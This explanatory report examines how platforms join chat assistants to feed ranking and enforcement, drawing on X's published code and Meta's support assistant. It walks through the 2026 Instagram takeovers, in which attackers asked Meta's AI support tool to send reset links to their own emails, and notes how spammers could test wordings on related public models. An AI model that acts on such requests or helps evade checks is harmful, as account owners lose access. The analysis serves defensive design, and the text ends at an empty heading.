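# Should a Platform's Chat Assistant Be Kept Apart from Moderation, Ranking and Account Enforcement?

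## What are a platform's chat assistant, ranking and enforcement systems, and how can they be joined?

Large online platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X use AI for several different jobs. A chat assistant is an AI model that talks with a platform's users, either as a general helper (Grok on X, Meta AI on Facebook) or as customer support. A ranking system chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Enforcement is the action a platform takes against content or accounts under its own rules, such as removing a post, reducing its visibility, stopping it from earning money, suspending its author or referring the author to the police. Similar AI models can now do all of these jobs, and some companies have begun to let the assistant view users' accounts and make changes to them. Whether the assistant should be kept apart from the other systems is a question of security, privacy, law and usefulness.

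### One post and one suspension

Imagine that a screenshot of a false headline about public health is spreading. A user changes two words, which makes the headline accurate, and posts her version. The platform is also imaginary, but most of what follows matches Meta's published descriptions of Facebook.

First, the ranking system sets how high her post appears in her friends' feeds. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes four steps. The system gathers everything shared by a person's friends, groups and followed Pages, except posts flagged for breaking the platform's rules. It then collects signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how many friends liked it, and a small model narrows the selection to about 500 posts. Other models predict how the person will react to each of these. Finally, the system gives each post a relevance score and shows the posts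 roughly in order of score.

X published an updated version of its feed code in May 2026. The code scores a post by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight for that reaction, then adding up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. For example, if a like had a weight of 1 and a report had a weight of −20 (these weights are invented), a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report would score 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and rank lower in the feed.

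The ranking system uses a lot of data about people's behaviour, but it changes only which posts they see and in what order. It cannot delete the screenshot or touch the author's account, but it does use the results of enforcement. Meta says the thousands of signals for Facebook's feed include the number of confirmed violations on an author's account and whether a post probably breaks a rule. When the ranking system moves posts that the platform considers problematic lower in the feed, it is carrying out an enforcement decision, so the two systems are not fully separate even without a chat assistant.

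By noon the enforcement system has flagged our user's screenshot, and the platform deletes her post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The technology also acts on new posts that match, or nearly match, earlier violating ones. Meta's example of where this goes wrong is a screenshot much like hers, in which two small changes have made a misleading headline true. People see the difference easily, but it is hard for software to detect.

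The company has since started to use more advanced AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, describes a plan to move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently outperform the existing ones in tests, while people keep making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

When Meta removes content, it may also add a strike to the author's account, depending on the content's severity, its context and when the user posted it, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, lists the penalties for most violations on Facebook: a warning for the first strike, limits on particular features for two to six, a one-day ban on creating content at seven, and a 30-day ban at ten. But Meta's *Disabling accounts*, which is eight months newer, allows 30-day bans or even removal of the account after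 five strikes. For some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation content, Meta removes the account immediately.

Our user already has several strikes, and in the afternoon the platform suspends her account. A suspension is an account action, meaning any change to an account's access or status, including helpful ones such as a password reset or the reinstatement of an account after a mistake. Enforcement systems read posts, past decisions and signs of how an account behaves. They have much more power than ranking systems because they can remove both a post and its author from the platform.

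In the evening she opens the chat assistant and asks why. The assistant receives her message, the company's instructions, and any records that other software supplies. With only the public help pages, it could explain strikes in general and might quote either of the two thresholds above, but it could not identify which of her posts was at fault. It produces only text, so on its own it cannot change anything.

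### How a language model acts

The assistant is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers who want it to do more than write give it a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the details that a request must contain. The model can then emit a tool request, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Other software carries out the request. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models.

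For the suspended user, the sequence might go like this:

1. The platform's software sends the model her question, together with the list of tools.
2. The model emits a request for a tool that looks up an account's status.
3. The software runs the lookup and finds that the account is under suspension because of the screenshot.
4. The software sends this result back to the model as more text.
5. The model writes its answer to her, or emits another request, perhaps for a tool that files an appeal.

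OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop. Its examples of tools include one that fetches a given user's account details and one that issues refunds.

The model's powers therefore depend on the tools in its list and on what the software behind them allows, so the same model can be harmless in one product and powerful in another. Small choices in the software also affect those powers. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in details that their code already has, such as the order number for a refund. A platform that followed this advice could take the account number from the user's login, and the model could not then specify somebody else's account.

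Prompt injection makes tool requests risky. It happens when an AI model is given text to process and follows an instruction contained in it. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) explains that the problem may never go away entirely, because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

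### Four connections

A platform can join its assistant to the other systems in at least four ways, and it can use any one of them without the others.

One way to join these systems is to use the same AI model, or models from the same family, for both conversation and ranking or enforcement. X's feed code ranks posts with a neural network that its developers adapted from Grok-1, an earlier member of the family behind the Grok assistant. This does not by itself connect the feed to the assistant. The ranking network outputs probabilities of likes and reports, and a chat model running elsewhere would neither receive those numbers nor be able to change them. The two models might well share weaknesses, though, since wording that misleads one model could also mislead a closely related model.

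Sharing data is another way to join the systems. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the posts, reels and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about tents may then see more tents in their feed. The assistant needs no power to reorder the feed for this to happen, and a completely different model can rank the posts. Data can also flow the other way, as when an assistant receives a removal record to explain the removal.

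An assistant can also be given the power to act. Meta's *Customer support* says that the company's support assistant will provide information, guide users through steps or take action for them, and only the last of these requires a tool that changes something. The actions that Meta (2026) lists include resetting passwords and updating profile settings. An assistant whose only tool resets passwords would need no moderation records, and it could run on a model that the platform uses for nothing else. If a fixed message written by staff confirmed the reset, the model would not have to speak for the company either. The danger of this connection depends on the tools, and David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

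Lastly, an assistant can speak for the company, so that users are entitled to treat its statements as the company's own. The standard example is Air Canada's chatbot, which led a customer named Moffatt to believe that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot played no part in payments. Refunds had a separate form, and an employee rejected the claim. A Canadian tribunal still held the airline responsible in 2024. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, by the law firm Dentons, reports that the employee had admitted the chatbot used "misleading words". Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reports that the tribunal found it "remarkable" that Air Canada had suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

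Each of the four connections can be present or absent, which gives sixteen possible arrangements, and more if we specify whether each connection leads to ranking, enforcement or both. A company could truthfully call its assistant isolated because it has no tools, even though every conversation feeds the advertising system. Another company could keep all conversations private and still let the assistant lock accounts.

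Which connection a user needs depends on what she wants to do. The suspended user needs shared data to find out which post caused the trouble. To get her account back through the chat, she needs an assistant that can act, even if it can only file an appeal. If she wants to rely on what it tells her about the deadline, it has to speak for the company. A shared model doesn't help her directly, although it may save the platform money.

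### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or program can both start and complete a sensitive action. A clerk who can both request and approve a payment can steal without help, so many organisations have someone else approve the clerk's requests. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, gives a similar example, in which the person who authorises paychecks should not also be able to prepare them. An organisation can apply the rule through fixed roles that no one may hold together, or it can apply the rule each time an operation is carried out. Under the two-person rule, which works the second way, any authorised person may begin an operation, but a different authorised person has to finish it.

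A platform's assistant could file a suspended user's appeal and leave a human reviewer or a separate program to decide whether to reinstate her. The protection this division offers depends on how independent the two parties are. If the program that approves requests is a copy of the model that files them, one cleverly worded message might get past both. The main positions on isolating the assistant differ on where to place this division and whether to have one at all.

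Under strict isolation, the assistant gives users general help but has no connection to ranking, enforcement or accounts. Under limited access through a checking layer, the assistant can read certain records and request certain actions, and ordinary software outside the model decides whether to allow each request for that user. Under full integration, the assistant can read anything relevant to a user's problem and resolve it from start to finish, which can include changing a moderation decision.

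## How closely are these systems joined on the large platforms today?

X and Meta have joined their systems in nearly opposite ways. X ranks posts with a model related to Grok and uses AI to find spam and catch creators who break its payment rules, but X's description of the feed mentions no role for the Grok chat assistant in this work. Meta has given its assistant more power, letting it change a user's password and some account settings.

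### How X builds a feed

Most of what outsiders know about X's systems comes from code the company has published on GitHub, a site where developers share software. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the code within a week and again every four weeks. The first release came on 20 January, and large updates followed in May and August. The GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the company X now belongs to, shows another update on 10 September.

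When someone opens X's For You feed, the software fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from followed accounts. Phoenix, the feed's main AI model, searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It represents the user as a list of numbers and each post as another list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the highest totals become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

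The remaining candidates go to the part of Phoenix that does the ranking. This is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chat assistants, and it predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. In January it predicted 15 kinds of action. By August there were about sixty predictions, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that its author made with the help of AI. The software combines them in the weighted sum introduced earlier, which in general form is:

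score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a probability and each w is its weight. X kept the weights back in January but had published them by August. Here are four of them, with invented probabilities for one viewer and one post:

| Action | Probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 2% | 5 | 0.100 |
| Copy the link | 0.5% | 20 | 0.100 |
| Report | 0.05% | −234 | −0.117 |
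| **Score** | | | **0.133** |

JOPR explains that the weight for a report is so large because the formula multiplies it by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so one report does not cancel out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), contrary to a claim that went around. In the example, raising the chance of a report from 0.05% to 0.2% would bring the score down to −0.218. The software squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, where they rank below everything else.

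A post from an account the viewer doesn't follow then keeps 75% of its score, so 0.133 would become about 0.100. If the same author has several posts competing, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. These figures may already be out of date, since Musk announced in October 2026 that the feed would rely less on signals such as likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

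After the posts are ranked, a visibility filter decides whether the user may see each one. The ranking software picks 50 posts for a feed of 35, because the filter will probably reject some. The filter can allow a post, cover it with a warning that the user can tap through, or drop it. It applies 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author, so an author's followers may see a post that X never recommends to anyone else. Some of X's spam detectors are set to catch as much spam as possible, which causes more false alarms. A false alarm does less harm when it hides a stranger's post than when it hides a post from someone the user chose to follow.

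On X, ranking and enforcement are parts of one process. The chat assistant's place in it is harder to determine, partly because of the names.

### What "Grok-based" means

X describes the ranking model as a "Grok-based transformer". Readers could easily take this to mean that the Grok chatbot looks through the day's posts and picks which ones to show them.

The ranking model has this name only because it was built from Grok-1's code. Nobody can hold a conversation with it. It also can't compare two posts and choose between them, because it scores each post independently of the other candidates. The software then sorts the posts by score.

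X's staff also have a large influence on the result. Phoenix estimates how likely you are to reply to a friend, and X's engineers decide how much that should count. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb from the system, but Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, found a hand-tuned sum of 22 weighted actions in the May code. In August, JOPR found that X had raised the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

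Of the four connections, this is a shared model, but only in a weak sense. If X replaced the Grok assistant with another company's chatbot, Phoenix would go on ranking posts as before. SpaceXAI also keeps the assistant's prompts (its standing written instructions) in a different GitHub repository from the feed code, although this is limited evidence of how the live systems connect.

### Grox, which reads the posts

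X's May update added a service named Grox, where a link with the chat assistant would matter more. Grox contains classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) for detecting spam, identifying topics and enforcing X's policies. Unlike the ranking model, it uses language models with written prompts, much as a chat assistant does.

In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras lists some of the judgements Grox attaches to a post: a quality score, a description, topic categories, a "slop score", a score related to minors, and whether Grok can edit the image. A separate scorer rates each reply from 0 to 3, taking into account the surrounding conversation. The public code doesn't show how X uses all of these judgements.

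The clearest account of Grox taking action is Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, one blogger's reading of the August code for detecting coordinated reply spam. A language model reads a thread and returns a list of suspected spam replies. Ordinary code then checks the list and discards it if the newest reply isn't on it, if the model flagged exactly one post, or if the person who started the thread has already replied to the suspected account. Otherwise, the code sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that the visibility filter can read.

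This is a modest version of separation of duties, in which the model proposes an action and other software decides whether to take it. Onyx calls it "the right way round", and it guards against some obvious errors. But none of the checks the blogger describes involves rereading the reply. If the model mistakes three fans with the same catchphrase for a spam ring, and none of the checks applies, their replies are ranked lower without a person having read them.

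The code doesn't look for this kind of spam under posts by people with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips accounts with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. Replies from Grok are exempt too, so the assistant can post in public threads without facing a check that applies to many of the people it's talking to.

Despite its name, Grox may not run on Grok. The code refers to a model from Google's Gemma family, and the blogger could not tell which model X uses in the live system. The choice of model affects security because anyone can test wordings on the public Grok assistant as often as they like. If a closely related model also judged spam, spammers could use what they learned from Grok to get past it. Testing on Grok would help them less if Grox runs on Gemma, but they could download Gemma for free and test on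 that instead.

### What the published code leaves out

The code shows fairly clearly what happens to a post and in what order. It is much less useful for working out why a particular post did badly, because it doesn't include the live version of Phoenix or the billions of parameters, learned from user behaviour, that determine its predictions. X has published only a small, two-layer demonstration model.

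The prompts for Grox are also missing. According to a comment in X's code, the company left them out to make the system harder to game. *What's missing*, an anonymous set of notes on the August release, also lists the advertising auction, some of the rule files and several severity cut-offs, which X replaced with the placeholder 9.99. Aras found that a central part of the May code would not compile because 16 of its files relied on a module that X had not released.

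In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers argued that the first release didn't offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. The later releases partly answered this criticism by adding the weights, the visibility rules and the spam code, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the live system matches the published one.

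In its May documentation, X lists the information that the feed software collects about a user, including followed topics, IP address, mutual follows and posts already served. Aras also found a step that guesses the user's gender and attaches a confidence score. X's list doesn't include conversations with Grok. This is some evidence that chats don't feed the ranking, but it isn't very strong, because the missing pieces include the code that builds a user's action history. That code would be a natural place to include conversations if X used them for ranking.

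### Grok and the creators' money

X has been more direct about using Grok against people who abuse its revenue-sharing programme, which pays creators for the attention their posts attract. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that anyone who solicits engagement three or more times (for instance, by promising to follow everyone who replies) would lose their place in the programme. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that Bier said Grok had become better at catching these violations.

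Losing a place in the programme is already enforcement, since it stops an account from earning money. The next step, in Bier's words, is that "your account will be forwarded to the policy team for suspension". So Grok finds the offence, and a team receives the account before X suspends it. How much this division of duties protects a creator depends on whether the team reads the three posts afresh or quickly approves a long list of names, and Bier did not say which. The words "for suspension" suggest that the outcome is largely decided by then.

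In the same announcement, Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in that payment cycle and would credit the paid views of re-edited uploads to the original uploader. A mistake here would take money from one user and give it to another, and both might reasonably want an explanation.

Either of them might naturally ask Grok. But "Grok" in Bier's announcement refers to X's AI in general, and using a Grok model to find engagement bait doesn't give the chat assistant access to the findings. A creator could ask the assistant why the payments stopped and get a fluent answer from a model that has no information about the case. The shared name makes it easier to mistake that answer for an informed one.

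### The labels, and who explains them

X has started to give users some of the missing information through a separate page called Under the Hood, which it released along with the August code. The page shows people labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach. Social Media Today reports that X first tested it with a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old. Users also need to have posted at least ten times in the previous month, according to Roboin Blog (2026). The blog's author tried the tool and noticed that X avoids the word "shadowban".

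The result is a file of aggregate statistics in JSON, a format meant for software. Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post* calls it practically unreadable for most users. Most of the possible labels concern adult content, spam, violence, impersonation and links to infected sites, and none concerns political content. Washenko (2026) reports in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* that X extended the tool in September to show when local laws have reduced a post's visibility.

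X's Keith Coleman suggested that users give the file and the published code to any language model to help them understand the file. This is an unusual way to join an assistant to enforcement data, because the user transfers the data manually and chooses which company's chatbot receives it. The chatbot needs no access to X. An outside chatbot also doesn't speak for X, so users can't hold X to a wrong explanation it gives them. Grok is a more awkward case. According to Onyx, the most widely circulated summary of the August code came from an account named Grok Bot, with the label "Made with AI". Readers might well have taken it for X's official explanation of its own rules.

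The labels are also an incomplete record. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, the same blogger found that high-reputation and grey-badge accounts are exempt from the label but not the demotion, so the software can still save a ranking score of zero for one of their replies. The owner of such an account could open the tool, find no label and conclude that X had done nothing. An assistant that could read only labels would make the same mistake, probably with more confidence.

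### Changing a feed by asking

Some features connect conversation to ranking but not to enforcement. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. In September 2025, Musk said that X's users would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, but the documentation that X published in May 2026 does not describe such a control.

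This connection is fairly safe because the model that handles the request needs only the power to change the preferences of the person asking. If it misunderstands "less football" and removes the tennis as well, the user will be annoyed for a few days. An attacker who got control of the feature could do worse, perhaps by filling someone's feed with investment scams, but could not lock them out of their account or delete their posts.

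Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets different organisations handle ranking and enforcement, a more complete separation than X or Meta has made. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a tool that shows Bluesky users how it ranks their feed and lets them change the ranking. MySky's makers, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, work at universities, not at Bluesky. They can reorder the feed of anyone who signs up, but they cannot suspend accounts.

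Some assistants only answer questions. When Reddit launched Reddit Answers in December 2024, it was a search tool that summarised discussions on the site and linked to them. A banned user could use it to find out what people say about bans, but not to get unbanned. Its limited role also meant that attackers had very little to steal through it.

### Meta's support assistant

By contrast, Meta used a single announcement in March 2026 to launch a support assistant on Facebook and Instagram and set out its plan for more AI enforcement. The assistant was available immediately wherever Meta AI was, while the enforcement change was to take place over "the next few years".

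Meta promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. Its tasks on Facebook, with Instagram to follow, carry very different risks. It can tell users why Meta removed their content, what appeal options they have and what happens next. It can report scams, impersonators and other problematic content, manage privacy settings, update profile settings and reset passwords. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with certain cases in the US and Canada.

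The first of these tasks involves data about enforcement, although Meta's wording leaves it unclear whether the assistant reads the record of a removal or just takes the user to the right page. By reporting a scam, the assistant can start enforcement, but it doesn't decide the result. It changes passwords and settings itself. Unlike an outside chatbot reading X's labels, Meta's assistant also speaks for the company, because it is the company's own support service and people use it for that reason. Meta also uses AI chats to personalise feeds and advertisements, so three of the four connections are clearly present. In March, Meta gave no details about the fourth, a shared model, and named neither the model behind the assistant nor the ones that enforce its rules.

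At Meta, human experts write the policies, train and test the AI systems, and make the "most complex, high-impact decisions". Meta's two examples of such decisions are reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts. If Meta had only removed the post with the corrected headline, the person who posted it could still appeal, but Meta's examples don't include appeals over removed posts.

To support its case for AI enforcement, Meta published several results from early tests:

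- The new systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, in which scammers tried to get people's login details.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes as a proportion.
- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% after a broader test.
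- The systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, where Meta had previously covered about 80 languages.

These are good results if they hold up, but they come from Meta's own tests and mostly lack a baseline. Five thousand scams a day could be most of the problem or a tiny part of it. A fall in the error rate can also overstate the fall in mistakes if the AI removes more posts. Suppose the review teams removed 1,000 posts and were wrong about 100 of them, a rate of 10%. An AI with a rate of 4% that caught twice as many real violations would remove 1,875 posts and be wrong about 75. The error rate would have fallen by 60%, but the number of wrongly removed posts would have fallen by only a quarter. The people affected would all need a way to appeal, and Meta says it will use the support assistant to improve that process.

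In another of Meta's examples, the AI prevented an account takeover during a test by detecting a login from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might have let these pass because each looks harmless by itself. But the support assistant can also reset passwords and update profile settings. To tell a thief from a customer who is getting help, the detection system would need data on which changes went through the assistant and how the assistant had verified the requester's identity. Meta did not describe any such link in March, and attackers later abused the assistant's role in password resets on Instagram.

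## What went wrong when Meta's support assistant could trigger password resets?

In April and May 2026, attackers used Meta's support assistant to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. They asked it to recover other people's accounts, and Instagram sent the password reset links to the attackers' own email addresses. The case is unusually well documented because reporters saw some of Meta's internal documents and the company described the cause in letters to state attorneys general.

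### Six weeks of takeovers

The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register of company reports. Some hackers may have known about the weakness earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* mentions Telegram discussions going back to March, when the assistant became widely available.

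Instructions spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day. By then strange posts had appeared on some prominent accounts. The Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, carried a message that the White House was "under Shiite control". Hackers also posted pro-Iran messages from the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. The first news report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, named the beauty retailer Sephora as another victim. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) added the home security company SimpliSafe, citing Meta's internal documents.

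Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that the hacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Isaac and Tan treat the hack as part of the same breach.

Many of the thieves wanted usernames. Short names from Instagram's early days, including common first names and country names, can sell for thousands of dollars each, and the hackers who publicised the method boasted of a collection worth more than half a million. Over 3,500 accounts lost their usernames, which is harder to undo than a stolen password. Europa Press' *La brecha de seguridad en la IA de soporte de Meta* (2026) explains that anyone can register an old username once it has been changed, so another account may be using it when the owner asks Meta for it back.

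Daring Fireball's *Hackers Stole Instagram Accounts Simply by Asking Meta AI* (2026) describes one victim, a friend of the blog's author with a three-letter username. At the end of May he woke up locked out of his account, and he spent a day asking the same AI support system for help without success. A few days later he sent the assistant a link to 404 Media's article, and it replied that it was aware of what had happened and that he wanted his username back. He then got it back, though he had no better way to prove he owned the account than the thief had needed. The article may have made the difference, or Meta may already have been restoring accounts that week.

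Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that it took only five to ten minutes to reinstate her account (*Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*).

A takeover can also lead to enforcement against the victim. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*, describes how Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents and complained to a federal agency, but Meta restored nothing until the New York Times intervened. The article does not connect her case to the support assistant, but it shows how much a stolen account can harm its owner.

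### Was it fixed on 1 June?

On Monday 1 June, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and people on the same Telegram channels said the method still worked.

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported a claim from one of those channels that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button from the app. If that was true, anyone who could send requests to the underlying service without the button could still use it as before. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, was among those who said they had lost a username.

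Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a more thorough response. The company says that on the day it discovered the attacks, it disabled the tool, which took the faulty code out of use, and cancelled every outstanding reset link the tool had produced. It also required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts again.

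Nobody has fully reconciled the two stories. Some thefts may have happened on Sunday but gone unnoticed until Tuesday, and Stone warned that Meta's clean-up would send some people password notices. National CIO Review's *Attackers Used Meta's AI to Seize Valuable Instagram Handles* points out that the reported takeovers may not all have used the same technique. The hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were still advertising stolen names for sale.

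### The missing check

The breach involved High Touch Support, an AI-assisted service for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users can ask it to email them a password reset link. Before sending the link, the system should check that the email address in the request is associated with the account, and reject the request if it isn't. It failed to do this and sent the link to whatever address the requester gave.

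In the videos that circulated on Telegram, the assistant also asked for a one-time code. The code went to the address that the attacker had just supplied, so it proved only that attackers could read their own email. Engadget suggests that the system relied on the requester's location as well. An unfamiliar location is a good reason to suspect a request, but a familiar one is very weak evidence of ownership, because many people live in the same city as the account's owner and others can fake their location.

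Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent by text message, stopped most of the damage where users had turned it on. An attacker could still change the password on a protected account but could not then log in with it. Engadget at first gave a different impression and corrected its article on 10 June. The hackers said their method failed on protected accounts, and Krebs on Security judged that even text message codes, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have kept attackers out.

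Meta and the hackers, who had little reason to help each other, agree that two-factor authentication blocked the attack. The main evidence against this comes from Wong, who said she lost a secondary account with two-factor authentication. She may be right, and that account may have been taken by some other method.

Two-factor authentication worked because the assistant could not bypass it. Nothing an attacker typed into the chat could produce the second code. A platform would lose this protection if it let its assistant switch off two-factor authentication for customers who had lost their phones. The protection was also optional, so it didn't help people who had never turned it on.

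Another defence, the AI that had caught an account takeover in Meta's own test, should have detected signs of the attacks. Thousands of Instagram accounts had a password change followed by a stranger's login, and many also had a new username. Meta's letter doesn't explain why its detection systems missed this for so long. They may have treated a reset through the company's own support tool as a sign that the customer was genuine.

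### 20,225 or 34,000 accounts?

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected, while its internal documents gave a figure of about 34,000 affected accounts. The two figures probably count different things, although some outlets, including Europa Press, presented the larger one as an increase when it came out on 9 June.

The 20,225 people met all of Meta's conditions: somebody reset their password through the tool, they had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person probably got into the account. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the owners. According to the internal documents, hackers breached about 20,000 of the 34,000 accounts, which is close to the Maine figure.

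That leaves nearly 14,000 accounts affected by the flaw that nobody is known to have entered. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* treats the larger number as a count of changed passwords. If that is correct, two-factor authentication probably blocked the login on most of the 14,000. This optional setting would then have protected about four in ten of the targeted accounts. Meta has not confirmed this reading, but it fits both sets of figures.

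The 20,225 victims probably include many people outside the United States. Meta reported 30 victims in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the country's population. At that rate there would be about 6,700 victims nationwide, though an estimate from two small states is rough. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all of the victims in the United States, but the Maine form doesn't.

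Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed. The attackers could have seen private messages, phone numbers, dates of birth and linked accounts.

### Who or what was at fault?

Meta blames ordinary software. It wrote in its letter that High Touch Support "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". By Meta's account, the assistant passed on a request as intended, and another program failed to reject it.

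Most of the early coverage blamed the chatbot. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security and the first report on Meta's letter, says hackers repeatedly tricked it. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. The security writer Schneier (2026) went further in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, arguing that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for the job. Meta had probably blocked this tactic, he wrote, but there are many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class".

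The attack seems to fit the term "confused deputy" better than "prompt injection", the term used by experts who spoke to Reuters. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate powers for someone who has no right to them. The message that 404 Media quoted has no instruction hidden in other material. It is a short, polite request to link a new email address, and a real customer who had lost access to an old inbox might write the same thing.

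A better model could have helped only so much, because no model can tell a thief from an owner when both type the same sentence and it has nothing else to go on. It would need to know which addresses belong to the account, and with that information, a line of ordinary code can do the comparison.

Schneier's objection is a good one if the model decides who gets the link, because Meta could train it to refuse one story and attackers would try another. The objection is much weaker if other software compares the addresses, because no story can change the result of that comparison. So his argument supports taking this decision away from the model, but it doesn't show that an assistant should have no part in account recovery.

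Meta's explanation reflects worse on its engineering than on its AI. It implies that the company chose roughly the right design, with a check outside the model, but released it without making sure the check worked. A simple web form connected to the same code would have had the same vulnerability. If Meta is right, isolating the assistant would have blocked this route to the faulty code without fixing it.

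A third explanation comes from Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter and talked to people inside Meta. He blames AI-written code that only another AI had reviewed, and deep cuts to the teams responsible for security. He reports that Instagram's Trust and Safety team had lost about half its staff to layoffs and a project to train AI. His evidence about the code is indirect, since he says only that the change behind the breach "looked like" one of these changes. He also suspects a link with the departure of Meta's chief information security officer, Guy Rosen, announced by Rosen on 2 June, but this is a guess.

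Gergely's explanation is compatible with Meta's, because it would account for how the bug got there. It would also mean that separation of duties had failed well before any hacker opened a chat, since one AI would have written the change and a similar one would have approved it, with no person checking either step.

The three explanations imply different repairs, but the basic fault in all of them is that a conversation could lead to a password reset when nothing outside it established who was asking. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that "the model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls".

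If the address check had worked, the reset links would have gone to the owners or to nobody, even if the assistant had believed every story. Making the assistant much more suspicious without fixing the check would have deterred some attackers, but others would have kept rewording the request until it worked.

A strict check can also keep out rightful owners, who often need account recovery because they have lost access to the email address on file or because a thief has replaced it. Before the assistant, getting an Instagram account back could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta's letter describes the fault as accepting addresses "not previously associated" with an account, which suggests that an older address might still be accepted. That would help someone whose address a thief had replaced, but a person who had lost access to every address would need to prove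 their identity another way.

The Next Web argues that a human agent would have asked for this proof. Many would have, but thieves have long stolen usernames by bribing or deceiving employees. The bigger difference is scale. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) notes that an employee who approves a fraudulent request makes one mistake, whereas an automated system can repeat the mistake around the clock for anyone who finds the right prompt.

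### What Meta changed afterwards

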